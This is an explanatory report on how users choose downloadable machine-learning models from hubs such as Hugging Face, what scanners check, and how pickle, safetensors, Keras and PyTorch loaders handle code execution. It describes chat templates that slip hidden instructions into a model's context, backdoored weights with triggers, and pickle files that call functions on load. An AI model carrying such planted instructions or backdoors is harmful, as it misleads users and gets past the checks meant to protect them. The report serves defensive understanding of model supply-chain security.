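# Trust in shared machine-learning models: how users choose them, what hubs check and what scanning vendors catch

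## What shared models are and what happens when one is loaded

A machine-learning model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for calculating with them. The developer's computers work out the weights during training, which for a large language model takes expensive hardware and a lot of time. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and knows the recipe can then run the model. A model is "open-weight" if the public can download its weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for models whose developers also release their training data and code. Claude and GPT are neither, because customers send requests to the company's servers and never hold the files.

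A model hub is a website where many publishers upload models for others to download. Hugging Face has been the main one worldwide since 2019 (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence*). Others include ModelScope, Kaggle Models and PyTorch Hub, which fetches models from the code-sharing site GitHub instead of hosting them. Uploading to Hugging Face takes little more than an account, so people who download models often run files from strangers on machines that also hold passwords, documents and company data. Few users can tell by looking at the files whether they are safe.

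### Why people download models, and how many do

The most obvious reason to use a shared model is that somebody else has already paid for the training. A business or university can adapt an existing model with its own data at a small fraction of the original cost. Some uses have no commercial supplier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. In some uses, open models also cost about a tenth as much as the best closed ones, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

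In September 2026, when Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, Nvidia's chief executive said the hub had more than 3 million models, 18 million users and 200,000 companies (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). In 2025 it had 13 million users and a little over 2 million models. 凤凰网 reports about 2 million new repositories in the first ten months of 2026, which seems to include datasets and demo applications as well as models. That is roughly 6,600 a day, far too many for staff to read through.

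Use is very uneven. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, and that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each. By August that share was 85.6%, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of the company's next report. The hub added only about half a million models between the two counts, too few to explain the jump, so the two reports probably count differently. On either figure, at least about half of the hub's models have had very few users who might have noticed something wrong.

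The typical download is a small model rather than a chatbot. Models with under a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads. In the August report, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers for search engines, stood out with 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Much of that traffic comes from automated systems that fetch the model again whenever they start, with no person there to read a warning.

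### Inside one repository

Each model on Hugging Face has its own repository, which the *Hub documentation* describes as a version-controlled folder. The publisher can change the files at any time, and the hub keeps the earlier versions. A repository for a language model usually contains most of the following.

| Part | Typical file | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | `model.safetensors` or `pytorch_model.bin` | Holds the learned numbers; by far the largest part, often split over many files |
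| Settings | `config.json` | Gives the number and size of the model's layers and the name of its architecture |
| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json` | Cuts text into short pieces and gives each piece a number |
| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja`, or a field in the tokenizer's settings | Turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads |
| Documentation | `README.md`, known as the model card | Carries the publisher's own account of the model, its uses and its licence |
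| Custom model code | `modeling_*.py`, `configuration_*.py` | Defines parts of the model that the user's software lacks |

Developers train a conversational model on text laid out in a fixed pattern, with markers showing where each speaker begins and ends. The model works properly only if new conversations arrive in the same pattern. The chat template is a short script that puts them in that pattern. It takes the list of messages, adds the markers and any standing instructions, and outputs one long string. Users normally see only the message they typed and the answer they received, not that string.

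Some shared models come with custom code because weights cannot run by themselves. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes file formats that contain everything needed to rebuild a model from formats that hold only the weights and need the structure to be supplied from elsewhere. For a well-known architecture, the user's software already contains the structure. But if researchers invent a new way of encoding word order, for example, the weights are useless without the matching calculation, so the researchers ship it as Python files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example. The model's repository includes `configuration_deepseek.py`, and the user in the example loads the model with `trust_remote_code=True`,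 which permits the repository's Python to run.

### Pickle, safetensors, GGUF and quantized copies

The weights themselves come in several formats, and the choice of format matters a good deal for safety.

PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries for building models, saves them in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can include function calls, so loading the file can run a program.

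Safetensors was a response to that problem, as Willison recounts in *GGUF, the long way around*. The format stores only numbers and their labels, and its designers intended it to be readable without running any code. A safetensors file doesn't describe the model's structure, which still has to come from the user's software or from Python files in the repository.

GGUF is the usual format for running language models on personal computers. The makers of llama.cpp, a program for running models this way, introduced it in August 2023, according to *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in PRONOM, the UK National Archives' register of file formats. Its appeal is that everything is in one file. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* contrasts this with the separate settings files in an ordinary safetensors repository. The GGUF file contains no Python, but it does include a chat template.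 Developers rarely work in GGUF from the start. They build the model in PyTorch or a similar framework, and someone then converts it.

That person usually also quantizes the model, storing each weight at lower precision. A model with 40 billion weights takes about 80 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, too much for nearly any home computer. At 4 bits it takes about 20 gigabytes, which a good graphics card can hold. The answers get slightly worse, but far more people can run the model.

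### What happens at loading

Loading a model means reading its files into memory so the model can run. With transformers, Hugging Face's library, a user writes a line or two of Python naming the repository, and the library does the rest.

1. The library downloads the files and keeps a copy in a folder on the user's disk.
2. It reads the settings and looks up the architecture in its own code. If the architecture isn't there, it imports the repository's Python files instead, provided the user has permitted this.
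3. It builds the empty structure and fills in the weights.
4. It sets up the tokenizer and the chat template, after which the model can take its first message.

Any program that starts during these steps runs with the user's permissions, so it can read whatever the user can read and connect to the internet. Security researchers call this arbitrary code execution, and it makes loading a model much more like installing software than opening a photograph. Siddiq and colleagues point out that harmful code in the copy saved on disk can run again on every later load, even when the computer is offline.

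### From the developer to the user's machine

In late October 2026, the trending models on Hugging Face's *Models* page included flint, a language model with 40 billion weights from an account named RecursiveSI. It had about 14,000 downloads. A GGUF copy of flint from a different account, Unsloth, was also on the list and had 178,000. The same list had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 117,000 downloads and another party's GGUF copy of it with 1.38 million. Each copy had roughly twelve times as many downloads as the original.

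This is now the normal route. The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of models in Alibaba's Qwen family, of which Qwen itself published 54. The August report, as Constellation Research quotes it, calls Unsloth "a community account" and ranks it the third-largest source of derivative models on the hub. Some converters are companies or research groups, and many are individuals working in their spare time. So someone who runs flint at home has probably relied on at least four parties: RecursiveSI, Unsloth, Hugging Face and the makers of the loading program.

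RecursiveSI trained the model. The user takes its word about what data it used and that it planted no hidden behaviour, because nobody can check either by inspecting the weights. The user also assumes that RecursiveSI still controls its own account. Siddiq and colleagues list account hijacking among the main threats, since the attacker inherits the victim's reputation.

A user who gets flint from Unsloth relies on Unsloth to have converted the model faithfully and added nothing. Unsloth writes the entire GGUF file, including the chat template, so the user can't judge the file by RecursiveSI's reputation, however good. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attack in which someone copies a harmless model, alters its code and uploads the result as an improved or more compatible version. An honest quantized copy has much the same description, so the two look alike at first glance.

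Hugging Face stores and delivers the files. Users trust that the file they receive is the one the publisher uploaded, that the account belongs to whoever its name suggests, and that any safety result shown beside the file means what they think it means. Companies often put a mirror or proxy between the hub and their staff, which adds another place where somebody could swap a file.

Finally, users expect the loading program to treat data as data and to ask before it runs anything. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in loading methods that their makers presented as secure, and each flaw allowed arbitrary code execution. A careful publisher and an honest hub would not have protected a user from these flaws.

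Siddiq and colleagues observe that hubs count on publishers to follow safe practices, while publishers count on hubs to isolate and verify uploads. Users tend to rely on the hub's reputation and on download counts. A file can therefore pass from publisher to hub to user without anyone having examined it.

### Four things that can be bad

A shared model can be unsafe in at least four separate ways, and a safeguard against one often does not protect against the others.

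A weights file saved in the pickle format can itself run harmful code when it is loaded, before the model produces any output. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier research that found pickle-based models on public hubs that stole credentials or opened a connection through which an outsider could control the machine.

The Python code shipped with a model can be malicious even if the weights file is harmless. Like a malicious weights file, it can lead to arbitrary code execution, but switching from pickle to safetensors does not prevent this attack. Code can also be dangerous without being malicious, because a publisher who knows little about security may leave a password in a script or call an insecure outside package, which an attacker can exploit later.

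The chat template can insert text into the conversation. For example, it could add a sentence telling the model to recommend a particular website whenever someone asks about banking. The model would follow the instruction, and the user would see only a confident answer. The malicious instruction is plain English, so no foreign program has to run on the user's machine.

Finally, the weights themselves can produce harmful behaviour. A developer, or someone who later retrains the model, can build in a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a certain phrase in the input. The file still contains ordinary numbers in an ordinary format, nothing improper happens when it is loaded, and the model may perform well on every test that lacks the trigger. The harm depends on what the user does with the output. A flaw in code that goes straight into a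 bank's software can do more damage than a wrong answer in a chat window.

### Scanners and their two kinds of error

A model scanner is a program that inspects model files for malicious content. Hugging Face runs several, some of its own and some from security companies, and shows the results beside each file as a scan label such as "Safe", "Suspicious" or "Unsafe". Scanners mainly examine code that runs, in the weights file or next to it, and harmful behaviour in the weights themselves involves no such code.

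A scanner produces a false positive when it flags a harmless model as dangerous, and a false negative when it passes a dangerous one. On a hub with 3 million models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one harmless model in a hundred would raise about 30,000 false alarms. If only a few hundred of the hub's models were malicious, nearly every alarm would be false.

Reducing the number of attacks a scanner misses tends to increase its false alarms, and vice versa. Ordinary PyTorch files in pickle format call functions to rebuild the arrays that hold the weights. A scanner that flagged every pickle file containing a function call would miss very few attacks that use such calls, but it would also flag almost every harmless model saved in that format. Flagging only calls already known to be dangerous would avoid those false alarms but miss any attack built from a call that wasn't on the scanner's list.

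## How users decide which models to trust

Users can check more than the scan label before downloading a model. The model's page on the hub also shows the publisher's name, sometimes with a verified badge, the number of likes and recent downloads, and the model card. The model may also have a rank on a public leaderboard. A user can check all of this in a minute or two without opening any files.

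Popularity starts to matter even earlier. *PTMPicker* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes how an application developer usually finds a model on Hugging Face. The developer picks one of 44 task tags, such as image classification, and gets a very long list, which the hub can sort by trending status, downloads, likes or date. The developer then reads model cards one by one until a model looks suitable. So the developer reads about popular models first, and the download count shown beside each one is a further point in its favour.

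### What each cue measures

| Cue | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's name | Which account uploaded the files | A similar name can belong to someone else, and an outsider can take over a genuine account |
| Verified badge | That an organisation controls a particular web domain | The organisation may never have checked the model's security |
| Downloads | How often people and programs fetched the files | Much of the traffic is automatic, and few of the people behind it inspect anything |
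| Likes | How many account holders clicked a button | Nobody has to run a model before liking it |
| Leaderboard rank | Scores on a fixed set of test questions | The test may not resemble the user's task, and a harmful file can hold a model that scores well |
| Documentation | What the publisher chose to write | A dishonest publisher can write a good model card |
| Scan label | Whether any scanner recognised something harmful | A file that no scanner can read may still carry the label "Safe" |

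The verified badge is probably the easiest trust signal to misread. As Siddiq and colleagues point out, it confirms an organisation's identity but is not a security audit. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face*, found that 199 of the hub's 6,243 organisations, about 3%, had a badge. With so few badges, users can't treat a missing one as a warning, because nearly every honest organisation lacks one too.

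Download counts are a weak guide to a model's quality. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) tested the 500 most downloaded models for classifying text as positive, negative or neutral. It compared their ranking by accuracy on tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news with their ranking by popularity. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly, and 0 that they are unrelated. On the easier tweets, the correlation was 0.27 for downloads and 0.16 for likes. When the researchers first trained every model further on the same data, as many users would, the correlation on easier examples fell slightly below zero.

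The paper's main example of a misleading count is german-sentiment-bert, which ranked 12th by downloads but 266th by accuracy on the easier tweets, which are in English. The model's downloads may well come from people who need a German model and are happy with it, so the example mostly shows that a download count reflects demand for models that do a particular job.

Most models have few downloads or likes. Among the roughly 250,000 models with a usable model card that Liu and colleagues collected in early 2024, the median model had two downloads in the past month and no likes. The two measures of popularity can also differ. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of 66,909 models, reports contrasting patterns between downloads and likes for quantized copies.

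Documentation is much more closely correlated with popularity than with quality. In the same 2026 study, popular models consistently had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to code and research papers. Kadasi and colleagues had four people check 39 items in each of their 500 model cards. The share of items with full information had a correlation of 0.62 with downloads, but only about 0.15 to 0.23 with accuracy in most of their tests. Good cards may attract users, or publishers may improve a card once its model becomes popular, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. About 68% of the cards had no information on the training data, and 96% had none on bias, risks and limitations.

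A model card can also put users at risk directly, since it often includes a few lines of code to copy. Siddiq and colleagues note that Hugging Face prominently warns about `trust_remote_code=True`, the setting that lets Python code from the repository run, but that code examples in model cards have no such warning next to the setting. Someone who copies the example may grant the permission without thinking about it.

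Scores and leaderboard ranks measure performance under the conditions of the test. In the Kadasi study, about 88% of the models whose cards gave a comparable score did worse when the researchers tested them. The paper says publishers overstated their results, which seems too strong. Almost none of the cards gave details of the evaluation data, so the researchers had to substitute data from a similar field, and models usually do worse on unfamiliar data. The drop still matters to users, whose own data will also be unfamiliar to the model. On 1,000 Reddit comments, the average score was 0.41 out of 1, compared with 0.74 in the model cards. These scores also wouldn't reveal a malicious weights file, because the file may still contain a model that performs well.

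The scan label is the only cue in the table meant to indicate security. Digregorio and colleagues showed how it can be wrong by uploading harmful test files to Hugging Face with the company's permission. Two of the files were in Skops, a format for models built with the scikit-learn library, and none of the hub's scanners supported the format. One scanner returned "No issue" and another "not a model", and the hub combined the results into "Safe". Users could not distinguish this label from the one on a file that the scanners had examined.

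### What users say they look for

The Jiang study gave the first detailed account of how people choose models. The researchers sorted Hugging Face users by how many models they had uploaded, wrote to the top 50 with paid accounts and the top 50 with free ones, and interviewed the 12 who agreed. Each interview took 30 to 45 minutes. The interviewees had each uploaded 4 to 2,500 models, and nine had paid accounts. The researchers stopped recruiting because no new themes appeared after the seventh interview.

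The 12 interviewees described much the same process. They decided whether an existing model could do the job, chose an architecture and then a particular model, tried it on their own task, and put it into use. They often went back a step, for instance when a model performed worse than described on its model card. Most of them started from models by large technology companies, partly because they expected the training data to be cleaner. Among the cues familiar from ordinary software, popularity helped most. One interviewee said that a model with many downloads "could be a good start point to try", and another thought that popular models were usually maintained and that popularity could indicate quality.

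Ten of the 12 interviewees complained about missing details, nine about models that performed differently from what the publisher claimed, and only three about security or privacy. They were heavy users at a time when the hub had about 60,000 models, and 12 people are too few to establish how common any view is. But the interviews show that experienced users already relied on popularity and brand, and that they tested models to see whether they worked.

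A newer survey, *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026), found a different ranking. It asked 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 developers whose public GitHub code uses them how important ten kinds of information were. Among the developers, 40% called the model's size critical, 38% the documentation and 35% the licence. Fewer gave that rating to leaderboard and test results (26%), downloads (14%), a known organisation (13%) or likes (8%).

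Popularity went from the most helpful ordinary cue in 2023 to nearly the least important in 2026. Differences between the two groups of respondents may explain part of this change. The researchers got the 95 developers' answers from 1,838 invitations, and people who reply to a long survey about documentation may care about documentation more than most. The wording also differs, and a cue can be useful without being critical.

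People may also underestimate how much popularity influences them. A developer who sorts a list by downloads and then reads ten model cards may remember the reading better than the sorting. Use is very concentrated. Kadasi and colleagues found 1,207 models for the one task they studied, and the top 100 had over 99.99% of the downloads. This suggests that people pay attention to what others use, although tutorials and default settings could produce the same pattern.

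The two studies agree more closely on security. Ajibode and colleagues asked people to pick their three main worries from a list of eleven. Among the developers, 42% were worried about models that don't perform as claimed and 19% about security vulnerabilities in the weights or code. Someone can take security seriously without putting it in their top three, so how people check models is better evidence. When asked how they verify a base model, 40% of the developers said they used tags and model cards, 35% research papers and 24% the organisation's reputation. Only 15% said they audited the model by hand or inspected its weights, and they may not have been checking for security problems.

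In one survey, only 9% of the users who answered said choosing a model was hard, although just 22% of the publishers said they fully documented more than 80% of their models.

### How the name of a setting changes users' confidence

Digregorio and colleagues studied trust more directly by showing people short loading scripts and asking how comfortable they would feel running them. They recruited through social media and by contacting professionals in universities and industry, and did not disclose that the study was about security, to avoid prompting security worries. The results cover only the 53 people who had loaded or shared models before, out of 62 who completed the survey. Of these 53, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI, nine in cybersecurity, and 11 in related fields such as data science and robotics. On average, they rated their machine-learning expertise at 3.47 out of 5.

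Two of the four scripts used Keras, a library for building neural networks, and were identical except for a setting named `safe_mode`. The other two used PyTorch and differed only in a setting named `weights_only`. With either setting on, the library blocks some of the content that could run code. Participants rated their comfort with each script from 1 to 10. They gave reasons for any discomfort, either by choosing from categories such as biased data, ethics and cybersecurity or by writing their own.

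| Script | Mean comfort (of 10) | Worried about code execution (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 (83%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 (15%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 (53%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 (25%) |

The researchers tested both changes with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between each person's two ratings by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases by more than chance would explain. For Keras, the p-value was about 3 in a billion and the effect size was 0.87 out of a maximum of 1. For PyTorch, the effect was smaller, at 0.42, but still unlikely to be chance, with a p-value of 0.0054.

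It is sensible to feel more comfortable with a protective setting switched on, since the setting blocks some attacks. Losing all worry is harder to defend, because the same researchers had found ways to run code in Keras with `safe_mode` on. The eight who still worried were four of the nine cybersecurity specialists and four of the 44 others. Over 90% of the non-specialists and five of the nine specialists therefore saw no risk of code execution once a setting with "safe" in its name was set to true.

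Both scripts with protection switched off can run arbitrary code, yet 44 people saw that danger in the Keras script and only 28 in the PyTorch one, and PyTorch got the higher comfort score. The most likely reason is that switching off something called "safe mode" sounds reckless, while `weights_only=False` sounds like a technical preference. Digregorio and colleagues also think the names may partly explain why `safe_mode` gave the bigger boost. Another explanation they offer is that with `weights_only=True` the user has to get the model's structure from somewhere else, possibly from a stranger's code. Participants may have seen that as a new risk, in which case some of their remaining unease was justified.

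When asked whether they would feel differently about a model from a hub such as Hugging Face that uses several security scanners, 39 of the 53 respondents (74%) said they would feel more comfortable. The question didn't describe what the scanners check.

The researchers call their findings indicative rather than representative. A small p-value shows that these 53 people changed their ratings, but it doesn't correct for how they were recruited. The participants also rated scripts in a questionnaire, and nobody observed them loading a model at work. Since every participant rated both versions of each script, some may have noticed that one setting had changed and assumed they ought to react to it, which could have exaggerated the jump. That wouldn't so easily explain why the two unprotected scripts got such different responses.

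### What developers discuss when a model needs custom code

Siddiq and colleagues collected what developers had already written about `trust_remote_code` and `trust_repo`, its equivalent for PyTorch Hub. Developers wrote these posts unprompted, whereas a survey may ask users questions they have never considered. The researchers searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and the Hugging Face forum for both names, and two of them removed threads that mentioned a setting only in passing. That left 612 items: 297 proposed code changes and 222 issue reports on GitHub, 27 GitHub discussions, 27 Stack Overflow posts and 39 from the Hugging Face forum. The two agreed only moderately on what was relevant (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so a senior colleague settled the disputes.

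One large theme is compatibility. Developers write that "the model fails to load" or that "it doesn't work", often with very little detail. Sometimes they have switched the setting on, but their tool doesn't pass it to the code that loads the model. In other cases a hosting service forbids remote code, or the installed library is too old for the model. Other threads are about confusing error messages and where in the program the setting belongs.

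These complaints matter for security even when nobody mentions it. When a model won't load, switching on `trust_remote_code` often clears the error, so granting the permission feels like a fix. Siddiq and colleagues found that many developers misunderstood what they were permitting. Some believed that the setting only let the library read descriptive information about the model. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the repository, which is a separate precaution.

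Many developers saw the danger. Some wrote about malicious code and company security policies, or said they couldn't tell which files would run or whether they would be isolated. Others refused to use the setting, and a few couldn't use it because a leaderboard or competition banned it. Their workarounds included copying the repository and editing the files by hand, which leaves the developer with a private version to maintain. Many wanted the makers of the main libraries to build in the model's code so that they wouldn't need the setting.

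The mix of topics is weak evidence of how much developers worry, because about 85% of the items are issue reports and proposed changes on GitHub, where people go to get broken software fixed. The same limitation applies to *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community*, in which Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues (2024) analysed 455 forum threads from 2020 to 2023. Only 9 of the 737 problems they recorded concerned privacy or security, while 106 were about using and understanding models. People post when a model won't load, but they have nothing to report if it copies a password without their noticing.

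### Is it reasonable to rely on reputation?

There is a good case for trusting a model without inspecting it. Proper inspection takes time and skills that most users lack. Known attacks are also few compared with the number of models on Hugging Face. Digregorio and colleagues cite a three-month search of the hub that found 91 malicious models.

Checking a model is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the model is malicious, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal this, *L* is the loss from an attack and *C* is the cost of checking. Suppose a check costs $200 of someone's time and catches half of all attacks, and a successful attack would cost $100,000. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than one in 250 such models is malicious. For a well-known model from an established laboratory, the true figure must be far lower, so a user can sensibly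 skip the check.

A publisher's name deserves more weight than the other cues. A company that has released models for years has more reason to be careful than someone who opened an account last week, because it would lose customers and standing if it shipped malware. The name only helps if the account is genuine and its owner still controls it.

The other cues are weaker because an attacker can choose them. Even if well-documented models are safer on average, that average comes almost entirely from honest publishers, some of whom took more trouble than others. An attacker will take trouble over the model card because users look at it, and an elaborate card takes very little effort to produce. Users need to know how often a malicious model looks this good, and they can't learn that from a correlation measured across ordinary models.

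Download counts can also mislead because each user may be relying on the others to check the files. A million downloads would be strong evidence of safety if even a small fraction of those users had looked inside the files and would have reported trouble. In the Ajibode survey, about one developer in seven did any direct inspection, and automated systems do none. Long and wide use is still some evidence of safety, because someone is likely to notice a crude attack on many machines by accident. It is much weaker evidence that a model contains no quiet attack, or that a recently replaced file is safe.

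In the Digregorio survey, the people who stopped worrying were mostly competent at machine learning but did not specialise in security. Such users far outnumber security specialists and are the least able to notice that a label covers less than its name suggests. The sample included few specialists, so the exact difference between the groups is uncertain, though its direction is what one would expect.

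It seems reasonable to use reputation to decide which models to try, but not to rely on it when loading one on a machine that holds passwords or customer data. The calculation above supports this, since *L* depends on the machine as much as on the model. Some users already work this way. Ajibode and colleagues quote one developer who keeps a model out of anything resembling production, or will "treat it only as an experimental baseline", when critical information is missing and the linked papers don't help.

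## Model files that run code, and the formats and loaders meant to stop them

A pickle file can run a program on the user's machine by design, without exploiting a bug. Python's *pickle* documentation opens with a warning: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." People who download models from strangers go against this advice. Developers have tried to protect them either by replacing pickle with a format that holds no executable code, or by keeping an expressive format and limiting what the loader will do with it.

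### How reading a pickle file can call a function

A model in memory consists of nested layers, each with its own arrays, settings and links to other parts, and there is no obvious order for writing them to disk. Pickle gets around this by saving instructions for rebuilding the model. When Python loads the file, it carries out the instructions one by one and keeps the intermediate results on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes items at the top.

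Suppose a file contains only the following six instructions.

| In the file | What Python does |
|---|---|
| `c`, then `builtins` and `print` | Finds the function called `print` in its own library and puts it on the stack |
| `(` | Marks the place where the function's inputs begin |
| `S'hello'` | Puts the text "hello" on the stack |
| `t` | Bundles everything after the mark into one set of inputs |
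| `R` | Takes the function and the inputs off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back |
| `.` | Stops, and returns whatever is on top of the stack |

The word "hello" appears on the screen, although the user only asked Python to open a file. The `c` instruction imports a function and the `R` instruction calls it. Pickle stores functions by name, so the file contains the name `print` but not the function itself, and Python looks the name up on the user's machine.

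An attacker doesn't have to write much code, because Python comes with functions that run any command the user could type, and a pickle file can call one of those as easily as it can call `print`. Python's documentation includes a harmless example in which the operating system prints "hello world".

Harmless models need the same instructions. A Python class can have a `__reduce__` method, which specifies the function and inputs pickle uses to rebuild an object of that class. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an array class that saves only a file name and the name of a function that reads the weights back from that file. Pickle calls the function during loading, as the programmer intended. So a loader has to consider which function the model file specifies, and sometimes the inputs.

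Pickle can also alter objects that already exist. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a third kind of security-sensitive operation, alongside importing and calling. Pickle needs it to fill lists and dictionaries, but the same instructions can change objects outside the model that Python was already using. Kellas and colleagues point out that a file can also overwrite one of the model's methods, so that the attacker's code runs after loading, when the user first tries the model.

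PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes the usual PyTorch file as a ZIP archive in which `data.pkl` holds the structure and separate files hold the raw numbers. Most of the file is therefore not pickle, and a few dozen malicious bytes in `data.pkl` can sit next to several gigabytes of harmless weights.

### Safetensors

Hugging Face released the safetensors file format in September 2022. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) describes its layout. The first 8 bytes give the length of a header, which is written in JSON, a common notation for structured data. The header lists each array's name, shape, number type and position in the file. The rest of the file is raw numbers.

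A header entry might describe a 4,096-by-4,096 array called `layer1.weight`, with 16 bits per number, stored from byte 0 to byte 33,554,432 of the data. The loader reads the numbers from that position and arranges them in that shape. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything, so an array named `print` in the header would load as an array with that name.

The safetensors loader still has to guard against malformed files. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) gives a hard limit of 100 megabytes for the header, so a file can't tie up the machine with a huge block of text. The official loader also rejects files whose arrays overlap, have unexplained gaps between them, or have lengths that don't match their shapes. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting* lists overlapping positions and malformed descriptions as remaining ways to crash a program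 or exhaust its memory. With the official loader's checks in place, that danger applies mainly to other software that reads the format with its own code. Independent auditors have examined safetensors, and Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in it.

Safetensors leaves out the model's structure, so users lose the convenience of a file that rebuilds the entire model. Digregorio and colleagues say that formats holding only weights "merely shift the trust problem" to whoever supplies the code. That seems a little harsh for a common architecture, because the code comes from a library the user already relies on, but it is right for an unusual architecture whose only code is in a stranger's repository.

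A repository with safetensors weights can also contain pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included a pickle file of training settings. Loading the weights doesn't normally open that file, but a user who wants to continue the training might open it.

Safetensors is mostly faster than pickle. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) timed both formats on 11 models, and safetensors was 1.24 to 1.87 times as fast to read on every one. For files of about a gigabyte or more, however, pickle was 1.26 to 1.51 times as fast to write, which saved up to 7.84 seconds per save with the largest model, an 18-gigabyte checkpoint of Llama-3.2-3B. Slower writing doesn't affect someone who downloads a model, since they read it many times and never write it, but a developer may save a copy every hour during training.

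### PyTorch's `weights_only` setting

PyTorch's developers kept pickle but restricted the program that reads it. With `weights_only=True`, PyTorch checks every import in the file against an allowlist of the functions and classes needed to rebuild ordinary arrays and simple values such as text and lists. The six-instruction file above would fail at its first line because `print` isn't on the list, so Python would never call it.

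The setting appeared in version 1.13, in 2022, but users had to switch it on. It has been on by default since version 2.6.

The loader that permits only listed functions works well against known attacks, and stopped all 84 malicious files in a test by Kellas and colleagues. But it also blocks harmless models that use other functions. The researchers examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and in 219 of them (15.4%) at least one file needed a function that wasn't on the list. Users downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Many of the missing functions came from well-known libraries such as NumPy, which handles arrays.

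When PyTorch refuses to load a model, the error message shown in its documentation gives the user two options. They can load the file again with `weights_only=False`, which "will likely succeed" but can lead to arbitrary code execution, or they can add the missing function to the allowlist. According to the message, users should do either only if they trust the source, but someone who has just spent an hour downloading a model may well choose the first option. For old files that contain a complete model object, the documentation itself recommends `weights_only=False`.

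Adding one function to the list is a much smaller concession, but the user needs to know what that function can do. Qin and colleagues note that some harmless image-recognition models need `getattr`, which fetches any part of an object by name. A file that can use `getattr` could reach many things the list was meant to block, even though the function looks harmless.

Users don't always choose whether PyTorch's protection is on. Flair, a text-analysis library, uses classes that aren't on PyTorch's list, so its maintainers switched the protection off inside their own loading function. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a Flair model with over a million downloads, which loads as unrestricted pickle when a user calls Flair's function as instructed. Users can prevent this by setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` on their machine, which overrides individual libraries' settings, but Flair's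 models then won't load.

The restricted reader has also had flaws. In April 2025, an advisory listed in GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) reported that a file could run commands even with `weights_only=True`. A blog post by the developer metriclogic26, *CVE-2025-32434*, gives the affected versions as 2.5.1 and earlier. The setting was off by default in those versions, so the users relying on it had deliberately turned it on as a precaution.

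A second flaw followed in January 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a file that could corrupt the computer's memory during a `weights_only` load and potentially run code. The record gives a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, but it also includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that found no exploitation at the time. PyTorch fixed the problem in version 2.10.0. But some users get PyTorch through their operating system, and Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, packaged in two Debian releases, as vulnerable.

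An allowlist can't prevent memory corruption, because the fault lies in how the reader handles permitted operations. PyTorch's documentation says that the developers try to prevent memory corruption but that it may still be possible, and that the setting doesn't protect against files designed to crash the program. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, says that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted one is equivalent to running untrusted code.

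### Keras `safe_mode` and Skops

Keras and Skops both try to keep the whole model in one file without using pickle.

A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive containing a `config.json` that lists the model's layers and how they connect. Keras builds the model from that list. Most layers are standard, but a developer can write a Lambda layer, which wraps the developer's own Python. The file stores that Python in compiled form, and a loader that accepts it can run whatever the developer wrote. With `safe_mode=True`, the default, Keras won't load such code, so users can't load models with Lambda layers of this kind. They also have to register any other custom parts in advance.

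Skops, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, is for scikit-learn, a library for older and usually smaller kinds of model. A `.skops` file is also a ZIP archive with a JSON description inside, in this case a tree of the objects that make up the model. Skops has a list of trusted types. Before loading a file, the user lists any other types in it, reviews them, and passes the approved ones to the loader. Loading fails if the user leaves one out. This is more flexible than a fixed allowlist, but it leaves a difficult judgement to users who may know nothing about Python's internals.

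### When JSON is as dangerous as pickle

As a notation, JSON deserves its good reputation for security. A JSON file can hold text, numbers, lists and labelled values, and reading it doesn't call any function in the file. Python's documentation recommends it as a safer choice for untrusted data.

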